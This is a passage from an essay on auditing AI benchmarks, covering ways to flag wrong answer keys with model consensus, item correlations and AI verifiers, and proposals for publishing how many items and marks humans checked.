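For other pass rates, a computer finds it numerically. One suspicious pair isn't enough to tell which item is faulty, so the method averages each item's correlations with all the others and flags the items with the lowest averages.

The justification comes from the way people use benchmarks. Anyone who ranks models by average score assumes that the score sums up everything the benchmark measures about them. Truong and colleagues show that this assumption leads to the Rasch model, in which a model of ability θ answers an item of difficulty *z* correctly with probability

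1 ÷ (1 + e^(*z* − θ))

Under this formula, the chance of success rises with ability on every item, so every pair of items must have a positive correlation. A negative correlation means that one of the items is faulty or that the benchmark measures more than one ability. For example, a sound question about Thai grammar could look suspicious in a test of mostly logic puzzles.

The researchers applied the method to nine benchmarks, using published results from 40 to 91 models for each. Reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark. In the best case, 42 of the 50 were faulty, a precision of 84%. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news article, reports 84% as the result across all nine benchmarks, but the paper reports it as the maximum. Even so, the method is far better than picking at random. An earlier revision of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems,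 had found 88 faulty questions among 997, so 50 random picks would contain about four faulty ones.

The 84% includes grading errors as well as label errors. One flagged GSM8K question was sound, but the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". The reviewers' qualifications also varied. Two licensed medical professionals checked the medical questions, while the reviewers of five other MMLU subjects relied on public resources such as Wikipedia.

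Flagging by correlation and flagging by consensus miss different errors. If every model fails an item, there is no variation to correlate, so only consensus can flag it. Correlation can flag items on which models disagree, but it needs many varied models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organizations.

They also asked OpenAI's o1 model to review the first 100 GSM8K questions, and reported 98% precision in identifying invalid ones. People found 30 of the 100 invalid. With at most 30 correct flags, a single false alarm would bring precision below 97%, so the 98% may instead be the share of all 100 verdicts that were right. Of the 30 invalid questions, 28 had grading errors and only one had a wrong answer key, so the test gives almost no evidence about o1's ability to find wrong keys.

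### Searching for evidence

A model with a search tool can look for sources that support or contradict the answer key. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) used this method on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They flagged 1,140 questions on which most of their models disagreed with the key, and an automated verifier searched for evidence on 998 of them. It confirmed 238 label errors (23.8% of the 998) and classified 653 flags as false alarms. The other 107 fell into neither group.

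Berriche and colleagues warn that 23.8% is the precision of the flags, not the benchmarks' error rate. The 238 confirmed errors are about 0.5% of the 48,662 questions. That figure is only a rough minimum, as in any audit that checks only flagged questions.

People upheld 46 of 50 sampled decisions by the AI verifier. If the sample was random, the verifier's accuracy is probably between 81% and 97%. If its accuracy is 92%, as in the sample, and its mistakes are spread evenly, about 19 of the 238 answer keys it confirmed as wrong would actually be correct, and about 52 of the 653 flags it dismissed would be real errors. Both estimates depend on the human check, which is small.

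| Audit | Reason for the flag | Flags upheld | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and Vance | All 12 models agree on another answer | 63 of 69 (91%) | Annotators of an earlier audit, and Yue and Vance |
| Truong and colleagues | Low correlation with other items | At most 42 of 50 per benchmark (84%) | Reviewers with varied qualifications |
| *From Small to Large* | All 12 models miss the question | 65 of 107 (61%) | Claude Opus 5.5 |
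| Berriche and colleagues | Most models disagree with the key | 238 of 998 (24%) | A verifier with search |

The strictness of the rule probably explains much of the gap between the first row and the last. Requiring 12 strong models to agree gives few false alarms but misses many errors. Berriche and colleagues required only a majority, and several of their ten models were small.

Contrary evidence helps only somewhat when models agree on a wrong answer. In *Unanimously Wrong*, the researchers asked each question again, adding retrieved evidence against the unanimous answer. The models changed 14–27% of their wrong answers and 3–6% of their right ones.

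### How good automated verifiers have become

The best recent measurements of AI checking are for research papers, not benchmarks. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, University of Zurich economists Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how well AI systems find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. They classified such errors and measured recall, the share of known errors that a verifier finds. The first reasoning models had a recall of around 30%. About 18 months later, by February 2026, the best model found five out of six errors, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%. The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

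The 99% figure applies to papers with a single error, and recall falls when a paper has several. The verifiers' stated confidence is also too unreliable to use for deciding which papers need a human reviewer. For benchmarks, the single-error figure may be the better guide, since most items are short. But a verifier can check the data and reasoning in a paper, whereas it has to solve the problem itself when a benchmark item's key is just "190".

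Recall also leaves out false alarms. A verifier that objects to everything has a recall of 100%. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and 50 wrong keys, and a verifier catches 99% of those but also objects to 10% of the sound ones. It raises about 145 flags, of which 95 are false alarms. (The Zurich team did measure precision with the help of an expert, but on an earlier model, so the two results don't describe the same verifier.)

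False alarms were a problem in a recent audit of astrophysics papers. The auditor used Claude Opus 5.5 to examine 659 papers closely and announced 872 "major errors". The computer scientist Durrett asked the computational astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of these in papers Torrey knew (*In defense of astrophysics*, 2026). On the first, Torrey thought the paper's claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and found the proposed correction barely readable. Durrett concludes that many of the errors are the AI's own. This check was too small to show how many of the 872 reports are false, but it is enough to make the figure unsafe to quote as a count of real errors.

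### Is human coverage outdated?

There is a serious case that publishing how much of a benchmark humans checked is a waste of effort. Expert mathematicians had passed every FrontierMath problem before an AI-assisted review flagged about a third of them. Yue and Vance found 29 more wrong answer keys in one of the most closely studied benchmarks in the field. For *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, all of them real, including one in a theorem from his own 2023 paper.

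Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes a larger AI search for counterexamples to claims in mathematics papers, which supports the same conclusion. The search reported major errors in 5.95% of 656 papers posted before August 2026, but in only 1.46% of 137 posted in August and September. The second figure represents just two papers, but many mathematicians now run drafts through a model before posting them, which would explain a fall.

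If a model finds errors that experts miss, a good model finding no errors in a benchmark may be better evidence of quality than human review of most items. A benchmark maker with $20,000 to spend should certainly run the models first, because skipping that step today means missing cheap corrections.

But people decided which flags were right in most of these examples. Castillo-Ramirez checked all five himself, and Epoch planned a human review of the FrontierMath flags. Without human review, a reader couldn't tell a list like Castillo-Ramirez's from the astrophysics list. People can be useful for this even if they are no better than models at finding errors, as long as they are competent and make different mistakes from the models.

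### Mistakes that models share

If the key is wrong and the models give the same wrong answer, they agree with the key and nothing looks suspicious. Using two models helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

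Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 10% and their errors are uncorrelated, both accept only 1%. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written verdicts, both accept 3.3%. Reducing the correlation to 0.15 would lower this to 2.4%, while halving both error rates to 5% instead would lower it to 1.4%. A more accurate second checker is therefore often a better choice than one whose errors are less correlated with the first's.

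Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true-or-false claims. Pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Choosing the second model from another developer hardly helped. One set of tests took verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their text. There, changing developers cut the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but cut the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found that an auditor from a different family shared no fewer errors with the judge it was meant to check. The strongest current models make fewer errors than most of these, but earlier work that Gorbett and colleagues cite found that models' errors become more correlated as they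 improve.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. A benchmark maker can ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must have made the same error. But if both answer no to the first and yes to the second, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error. Confident misconceptions, the errors most likely to get into an answer key, produce this second pattern.

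Shared mistakes also bias corrections to a benchmark. Suppose a model takes a 1,000-item benchmark with 50 wrong answer keys. The makers review every item where the model disagrees with the key and correct every wrong key they find.

| Items | Number | Marked right before | Marked right after | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound key | 950 | 760 | 760 | 760 |
| Wrong key, model gives the right answer | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
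| Wrong key, model makes the same mistake | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong key, model makes another mistake | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 770 | 800 | 790 |

The score was 2 points too low before the repairs and is 1 point too high after them. This kind of repair cannot lower the model's score, because the makers only look at items it failed. Correcting the keys that Yue and Vance found would give each of their 12 models 61 more right answers, or 1.1 points. A model outside the group would lose marks wherever it had matched the old keys, so the method also favours models that resemble those used to flag the items.

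The higher scores may still be closer to the truth, as they are here. But a rise in scores after a model-led repair isn't independent evidence that the repair was good. To find the ten undetected errors, someone has to check items on which the models and the answer key agree, preferably without seeing either answer.

### Answers with machine-checked proofs

Some mathematical benchmarks ask for a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Human review of the reasoning adds very little to these proofs. An Anthropic mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers, in millions of lines of Lean. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two leading Lean organizations confirmed the proof the next day, though mathematicians could hardly read it. Requiring people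 to check the steps would have delayed the result for years without making it more certain.

Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what the question's author intended. In the earlier example of the polygon with 20 sides, someone might translate "diagonal" into Lean as "any pair of different corners". Lean would then accept a valid proof that the polygon has 190 diagonals, a count that wrongly includes the 20 sides.

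*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives real examples of AI systems changing the meaning of mathematics as they translate it into Lean. It also proves that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a problem it describes as harder than the halting problem. In one example, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, the paper shows that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. This is an objection to using Lean as a check on the written argument, not to the theorem that Lean verified.

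Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks, which require different amounts of human work. If the benchmark's makers supply the formal statement and the model only has to prove it, a person can check the statement once, and Lean can then grade any number of proofs. If the model also translates the statement, each response may contain a different mistranslation, so people have to check a sample of every model's responses.

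The person who checks the statement needs to know both the mathematics and Lean, and has to read the definitions the statement relies on as well as its last line. This is usually much less work than reading the proof. The first reviewers of Epoch's 68 Erdős problems were not Lean experts, so having such a person check the statements is the most useful human check still to do.

### Counting machine and human checks

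Machine checks don't count toward either coverage figure, but they are still worth reporting. In Berriche and colleagues' audit, an AI verifier examined 998 labels and people reviewed 50 of its decisions. "We verified 998 labels" would be true, but most readers would assume a security expert had checked all 998. Listing machine and human checks in separate rows prevents this misunderstanding. Here is an example for an imaginary benchmark of 2,000 items.

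| Check | Checker | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare models' answers with the key | 12 named models | 2,000 | 120 flagged |
| Search for evidence on the flagged items | AI verifier | 120 | 70 judged faulty |
| Solve the flagged items blind | Qualified people | 120 | 60 faulty |
| Solve random unflagged items blind | Qualified people | 200 | 4 faulty |

Item coverage is 16%, because people checked 320 of the 2,000 items, although software examined them all. The last row gives an estimate of how many faulty items the models missed. If 2% of the 1,880 unflagged items are faulty, the models missed about 38 and caught roughly three fifths of all faulty items. Because the sample contained only four faulty items, the number missed could be from about 15 to 95.

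The makers should also publish an item-by-item comparison of the verifier's verdicts with the human reviewers' verdicts. Suppose the reviewers agreed with 55 of its 70 objections and found 5 more faulty items among the 50 it cleared. Those results would be much better evidence of how well the verifier works on this benchmark than its recall on economics papers.

When a person reads a model's explanation and agrees with it, that is a shallower check than solving the item blind, so it needs its own row. Truong and colleagues propose this kind of check to save experts' time. It works well for grading errors, which are obvious once someone points them out, but less well when the explanation is a persuasive argument that a correct answer key is wrong.

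For every machine check, benchmark makers should publish the model's name and version, the instructions they gave it, and the date. Verifiers improved so quickly between early 2025 and mid-2026 that a clean result from the start of that period is now weak evidence. Rerunning the check on a newer model takes little work, and people then need to review only the new flags and a fresh sample of the items still unflagged.

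## Publishing the figures, and who could require them

Benchmark makers could publish their counts of human and machine checks through one of the several existing standards for describing datasets and tests. Adding a few numbers to one of these would be easier than persuading everybody to adopt a new standard. Some existing fields come close to recording how much of a benchmark was checked, but most of those are for descriptions rather than counts.

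### The nearest fields in existing standards

Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. The industry consortium MLCommons maintains it, and the current version, 1.1, dates from January 2026 (MLCommons, *Croissant Format Specification*, 2026). An extension for responsible AI covers topics such as how people labelled the data. It builds on two earlier templates for documenting datasets, Datasheets for Datasets and Data Cards (*Croissant*, 2024).

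*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 Croissant fields with one-line definitions. The fields closest to validation are "annotation quality analysis", "labels per data item" and "annotator demographics". None of the definitions mentions the share of items checked or a breakdown by subject, though a benchmark maker could report both under "annotation quality analysis".

Arda and colleagues also surveyed 602 papers about datasets and recorded which of these facts each one reports. A language model read all the papers, and people then checked its entries for 102 of them.

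| What the paper reports | 102 papers with human-checked entries | 500 papers read only by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 100% | 100% |
| Known limitations | 95% | 90% |
| How people or models labelled the data | 93% | 85% |
| Analysis of annotation quality | 67% | 43% |
| Number of labels per item | 57% | 41% |
| Annotator demographics | 43% | 30% |

The papers describe popular datasets of all kinds, not only benchmarks. The researchers chose the 102 by hand and the 500 by number of downloads, so the gap between the columns may come from differences between the papers as well as from the model's mistakes. Still, in both columns, dataset makers nearly always explain what their data is for and often leave out who labelled it and how well. The 67% is probably well above the share that report item coverage, since a paper could qualify by giving only an agreement statistic.

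People can also disagree about whether a prose field is accurate. At least three people judged whether each of the model's entries matched the paper. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.96 out of 1 on whether a dataset is still being updated, but only 0.45 on the analysis of annotation quality. A numeric field would leave less room for such disagreement.

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) score the benchmarks themselves in *BetterBench*. They interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers, and drew up 46 criteria worth up to 15 points each. On the criterion "Domain experts are involved", a benchmark gets all 15 points if a single co-author has a professional or academic background in its domain. The invented benchmark of maths, biology and law items could earn full points for having one mathematician among its authors, even though nobody checked the law items.

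Another criterion, on automatic grading, gives a benchmark full points if its makers describe how they validated the grader and what they found, however few marks they checked. A benchmark that relies entirely on human marking gets none, because Reuel and colleagues want benchmarks that are cheap to run and free of human graders' biases. That makes sense for usability, but it means a benchmark marked entirely by specialists scores lower here than one with an untested automatic grader, which gets 10 points.

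The design score hides these gaps further because it is the plain average of 14 criteria. A benchmark with no expert involvement and an untested automatic grader would still score 13.6 out of 15 if it got full points on the other 12. Reuel and colleagues consider 10 reasonably good. They also provide a checklist for benchmark makers, but it has no question about how many items or marks a person checked.

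In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) come closest to asking for coverage. Their standard is for AI companies that test whether a new model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The companies publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies the model. STREAM sets out the minimum the card must contain and what earns full credit.

A company has to give the qualifications of the people who wrote the answer key. For full credit, it must also state "whether any validation or quality control measures were taken" and briefly describe them, but it doesn't have to report how many items they covered. If the company uses a public benchmark unchanged, the minimum is to name the benchmark and its designers' institution, so the card may contain nothing about checking unless the benchmark's makers published something to copy.

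The requirements for marks are stricter. If people grade the answers, the company must report their number, qualifications and level of agreement to get full credit. If a model grades them, the company must state whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts or another automatic grader. For full credit it must also report the level of agreement and whether the comparison covered all the answers or a subset. The sample wording goes further than the rule and reports that three people with doctorates in microbiology marked a random 192 of 1,920 responses, a grading coverage of 10%. A company that wrote only "a subset" would still meet the requirement, and one that compared nothing could get full credit by explaining why. This fits the standard's purpose of assessing reporting rather than the quality of the test.

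| | Croissant 1.1 | *BetterBench* checklist | STREAM, version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items checked | Could go under annotation quality analysis | Not required | Quality control, without a count |
| Checkers' qualifications | Nearest field is annotator demographics | Whether domain experts took part | Qualifications of key writers and human graders |
| Results by subject | Could go under annotation quality analysis | Not required | Not required for checks of keys or marks |
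| Checks of marks | Covers datasets, not models' answers | Whether anyone validated the automatic grader | Agreement, and whether it covers all answers or a subset |

### A completed disclosure

The team behind the invented benchmark could put everything a reader needs in one table. The item counts below come from the earlier example, in which the team checked 660 of 2,000 items, but the details about the checkers and the marks are new. Ten models have taken the test, producing 20,000 marks.

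| | Maths | Biology | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,200 | 600 | 200 |
| Items checked by a qualified person | 600 (50%) | 60 (10%) | 0 |
| Depth of check | Solved without seeing the key | Solved without seeing the key | None |
| Choice of items | Random | Random | None |
| Checkers | 5 people with maths doctorates, 2 of them authors | 1 person with a biology doctorate, not an author | None |
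| Agreement before discussion | 94 of 100 items that two people solved | Unknown, only one checker | None |
| Faulty items found | 12 | 12 | Unknown |
| Error rate before repairs (95% interval) | 2% (1.1–3.5%) | 20% (12–32%) | Unknown |
| Faulty items fixed | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Estimated faulty items left | 12 | 108 | Unknown |
| Marks given to models | 12,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Marks checked by a qualified person | 300 (2.5%), 30 per model | 100 (1.7%), 10 per model | 0 |
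| Wrong marks found | 6 | 5 | Unknown |
| Version and date of item checks | 1.0, September 2026 | 1.0, September 2026 | None |
| Version and date of mark checks | 1.1, October 2026 | 1.1, October 2026 | None |

The law column is nearly empty, but it is probably the most useful part of the table, because a law firm can see from it that nobody has established whether the legal answers are right. The word "unknown" in the row for faulty items also matters, because a zero would suggest that somebody had checked for them.

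The table lists two versions because the team repaired the 24 faulty items between checking the items and checking the marks. Without both versions, a reader couldn't tell whether the 20% error rate in biology applies to the released benchmark or an earlier draft. Testing an eleventh model raises the number of marks to 22,000, so the table needs a new date even if nobody has checked anything more.

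Makers should fill in the row on depth with particular care, because even a thorough human review can leave the answers strongly influenced by whoever drafted them. In Arda and colleagues' own benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted every entry in the answer key, and at least three people rated each one against the relevant paper. For ten papers, the researchers then made a second key in the same way from drafts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each model scored higher against the key based on its own drafts: GPT-5.4 scored 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.67 against the other key, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.82, compared with 0.63. The ranking of the remaining models hardly changed, so the key is still useful for comparing them. But saying that three people checked every entry would be misleading without adding that they started from a model's draft.

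A table of this size won't fit in a system card that covers 40 benchmarks, but one sentence can include the main figures, for example "Specialists solved 660 of 2,000 items blind (600 in maths, 60 in biology, none in law) and checked 400 of 20,000 marks." Anyone who quotes a score could copy that sentence too.

### Publishing a record for each item

A summary table gives counts only for categories chosen in advance. A hospital can't tell from the biology column how many pharmacology items a person checked. It could count them if the benchmark's makers published a short record with every item, giving the checker's code, the depth and date of the check, whether the item was chosen at random, and the result.

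*MexRegQA*, the benchmark on Mexican financial regulation, already does a simple version of this reporting with its "verified" flags, which are false on all 192 items because no domain expert has checked any of them. In their October 2026 paper, Hu and colleagues also describe a "verification ladder" that lists which checks AI agents made and which nobody made, and ask other researchers to cite it. They classify 314 model responses by how the model behaved when its source text lacked the full answer, and flag every label as not verified by a human.

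Hu and colleagues also withdrew their only human check of the marks. A co-author who works in sales to the financial sector compared a set of 40 model answers with the answer key. The marks in his file matched the majority of the model judges on 34 answers (85%). He later reported that he had skipped three answers and had trouble understanding many of the questions, yet the file contained a mark for all 40. The researchers couldn't establish where the extra marks came from, so they now report no human agreement figure. The 85% figure would have looked like decent support for the judges, and readers would have had no way to discover the problem.

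The questions, answer keys and flags are not yet public, pending a review of rights and licences, so outsiders can't check them for errors. Reporting a validation figure of zero doesn't make the keys more reliable, but it does let a bank see that it would need its own compliance specialist before relying on a score.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) makes the general case for publishing benchmark results item by item. The researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each item's record follows the same format and holds its benchmark's name and version, the input, the reference answers, and each model's response and scores. If the records also included the fields for human checks, anyone could calculate coverage for any group of items or recalculate a model's score on the checked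 items alone.

Item-level results can also expose faults that human checkers would miss. In one set of simple deduction puzzles, the solver works out which animal a character fears. When the researchers grouped these puzzles by which models got them right, the groups followed the answers. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" fell in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell in another. Part of the score therefore seems to depend on whether a model tends to name a particular animal, which a person could fail to notice even after solving every puzzle and checking every answer.

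An item that separates strong models from weak ones may still have a wrong answer key, so these statistics can't replace human checks.

### Private test sets

Many benchmark makers keep their items secret so that models can't train on them, and releasing item-level data would appear to defeat that purpose. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that published items are easier for AI companies to filter out of their training data, but this helps only if the companies want to filter them. The paper's other suggestions are more convincing. Makers can hold back some items, restrict access to registered researchers, or release items after a fixed delay. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards work over time.

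This dilemma doesn't apply to coverage figures, because readers can't learn anything about the biology items from how many of them a person solved. If the invented benchmark were private, its maker could publish the whole disclosure table without revealing any questions. If a category's name is itself sensitive, such as a specific pathogen, the maker can merge that category with others.

The harder problem is trust, since outsiders can't confirm the figures. STREAM has a partial solution for sensitive details. A company can leave them out of its system card if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints a statement from that body. A benchmark maker could use the same arrangement as follows:

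1. The maker freezes the set of items and publishes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would change if anybody altered a single character.
2. A public random number that nobody could have known in advance, such as a later lottery result, determines which items the checkers will solve.
3. The independent body confirms that the file matches the hash, that the checkers received the right items, and that the published counts match their records.

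The second step prevents the maker from sending only the best items to the checkers. Suppose specialists solve 100 items chosen this way from a private set of 500 and find four errors. The maker can then publish an error rate of 4%, with a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 9.8%, without anyone outside seeing a question.

Holding back only part of a test makes it easier to check. If the makers randomly split the items into public and private halves, outsiders can audit the public half and use its error rate to estimate the private half's. This doesn't work if the makers put their easiest or oldest items in the public half. Makers can also release items after a delay. Anyone can then compare the items' real error rate with the one the makers originally reported, which gives the makers a good reason to report honestly.

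Publishing how much of a benchmark humans validated matters more for private benchmarks than for public ones. Users of a public benchmark report errors, as did a reader who found a fault in a FrontierMath sample problem in five minutes. For a private benchmark, the makers' own checks may be the only ones.

### Who could require the figures

Benchmark makers should report item coverage, since they know how many items they checked. Whoever runs the models should report grading coverage, since they produce the marks and may use a different grader from the makers'. For a leaderboard or a company's system card, whoever runs the models is usually not the benchmark's maker.

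Conferences are the easiest place to start with item coverage. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest conferences in machine learning, now requires every dataset submission to its evaluations and datasets track to include responsible-AI information in a Croissant file. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* lets authors upload the file, see which fields are missing and fill them in. Coverage figures would fit into this process. A conference may not need to wait for a new version of Croissant to request them, because it can add questions to its own submission form. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* also describes its list of use cases as open to additions from the community.

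Software can detect when a figure is missing, but it can't tell whether a reported figure is true. To discourage false reports, a conference could choose a few accepted benchmarks at random, ask for the records behind their figures, and pay a specialist to solve 20 of the items that the makers had marked as sound. If 20% of all the items marked as sound were faulty and the specialist recognized every fault, the chance of finding none would be about 1%. If 5% were faulty, it would be 36%. The spot check would therefore catch gross misreporting but could miss small exaggerations.

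Conference rules don't apply to the many tests that companies publish on their own websites. Leaderboards could require the figures for these tests, because they choose which tests to run. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests in its index of model ability. Its methodology table lists each test's number of questions, number of repeats, response type, scoring method and weight, whether models can use tools, and whether the test is private. It has no column for human checks. Five of the nine tests are private, and together they determine 60% of the index. Two more columns, one for item coverage and one for grading coverage, would let readers see how much of an index depends on unchecked answer keys and marks. If a test's maker provides no figure, the leaderboard can enter "not published", which takes little work and puts some pressure on the maker to provide one.

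AI companies could include both figures in their system cards. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the spring 2025 cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. For most tests, two analysts independently judged each criterion, settled their disagreements with the third author, and sent the results to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met at least in part by one or more cards, and no card met the other seven.

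| System card | Criteria met at least in part, for its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

These cards show how uneven reporting is without a shared standard, though they predate STREAM and so don't describe current practice. All three companies used versions of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two did the reverse. Each company evidently could have reported what the others did. Reed and colleagues point out that some gaps would be easy to close by copying details from a benchmark's original paper. Item coverage would be one of those details if benchmark makers published it.

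Governments have the strongest reason to ask for these figures, because they may act on a score. According to McCaslin and colleagues, tests for dangerous capabilities are a key part of both the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and companies' voluntary commitments to the White House. Label errors can make a dangerous model look safe. One of STREAM's sample passages treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. Suppose a quarter of the items are faulty, and a model gets 70% of the sound items right but matches the answer key on only a fifth of the faulty ones. It will score 57.5%, and the company will wrongly rule out the skill.

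Reuel and colleagues suggest that regulators could accept benchmark results as proof of compliance only if the benchmark has a completed copy of their checklist or reaches a minimum score. A minimum score would be a poor guarantee, since a benchmark with no expert involvement can score 13.6 out of 15 for design. Requiring the counts would be better. The EU's AI Office could ask for them when a company submits test results under the code. The US standards institute, NIST, could recommend the same table in its guidance, which companies could adopt without a new law.

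### The case for a requirement

Voluntary disclosure puts honest teams at a disadvantage. Suppose two teams release benchmarks without having a person check any items. One team says so, as Hu and colleagues did, while the other only calls its benchmark "carefully curated". Most readers will trust the second benchmark more, although it is no better. If both teams had to publish the figure, both would report zero, and the honest team would lose nothing by disclosing it.

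Requirements have also helped in other fields. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of clinical medicine, where the CONSORT guidelines set out what researchers must report about a trial. Such rules work partly by reminding people in advance. A team that knows it must report how many items specialists solved, and how it chose them, will probably keep records from the start and may notice in time that nobody is checking the law items.

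Disclosure costs much less than checking. The planned audit of the invented benchmark would cost about $21,000, whereas a team that keeps a spreadsheet of its checks can produce the table by counting rows. A requirement to publish the figures doesn't oblige anyone to check more. A team could report zero, or "unknown" for an older benchmark whose makers kept no records.

### The case for leaving it voluntary

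In theory, teams would publish their figures without a rule if readers noticed when a figure was missing and assumed that nothing had been checked. The teams with the highest coverage would publish to stand out, and the teams just below them would follow to avoid being confused with those who had checked nothing. Eventually only teams with nothing to report would leave the figure out. But the popularity of benchmarks whose makers say only that experts reviewed them suggests that few readers notice a missing figure and hold it against the benchmark. A "not published" entry on a prominent leaderboard might change that without any rule.

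The burden on small teams is a more practical objection. Arda and colleagues cite a survey of authors accepted to the NeurIPS 2025 datasets and benchmarks track, in which 16% reported difficulties with their submission, mostly in hosting the data or generating the Croissant file. The survey leaves out anyone who didn't submit because of these difficulties, so the true share may be higher. A doctoral student has to fill in the forms close to the deadline, whereas a large company can assign someone to do it. Coverage figures are simpler to provide than a Croissant file, but each new field still adds work.

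Software can do only part of this work, and it can't extract a count that the authors never wrote down. Arda and colleagues offer a free tool that drafts the Croissant fields from a paper, but in their tests, models were still unreliable on the longer responsible-AI fields.

Reviewers may also turn a reporting rule into an unofficial minimum. Even if a conference says any figure is acceptable, a reviewer who sees "0 of 200" may reject the paper. This would most harm benchmarks for small languages and narrow specialities, where the makers may be the only qualified people. Some teams would respond by counting less qualified people as checkers. Others would give up on the benchmark, even though users of a small language may be better off with an unchecked test than with none.

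This objection has no complete answer, because reviewers are sometimes right to care. A medical benchmark with no medical checks deserves hard questions, especially if its authors had the money to pay a doctor. But a conference can ask reviewers to judge a paper's claims against its figures. A team that reports no checks has done nothing wrong if it presents its scores as provisional, but it should have to justify announcing that models now outperform doctors.

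The last objection is that it is too early to fix a format. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM an evolving standard and expect to revise it. Researchers don't agree on who is qualified to check an ethics question, or on how to record an item that AI agents verified and a person skimmed. A detailed rule written now could force makers into categories that soon look wrong, which is a good reason to require little at first. It would be enough to report how many items there are, how many of them people checked, how many marks people checked, and, in a sentence, who those people were and what they did. Each subject that gets its own score would need separate counts. The counts would still be meaningful if the definition of a qualified checker changed, because readers could apply the new definition to the description.
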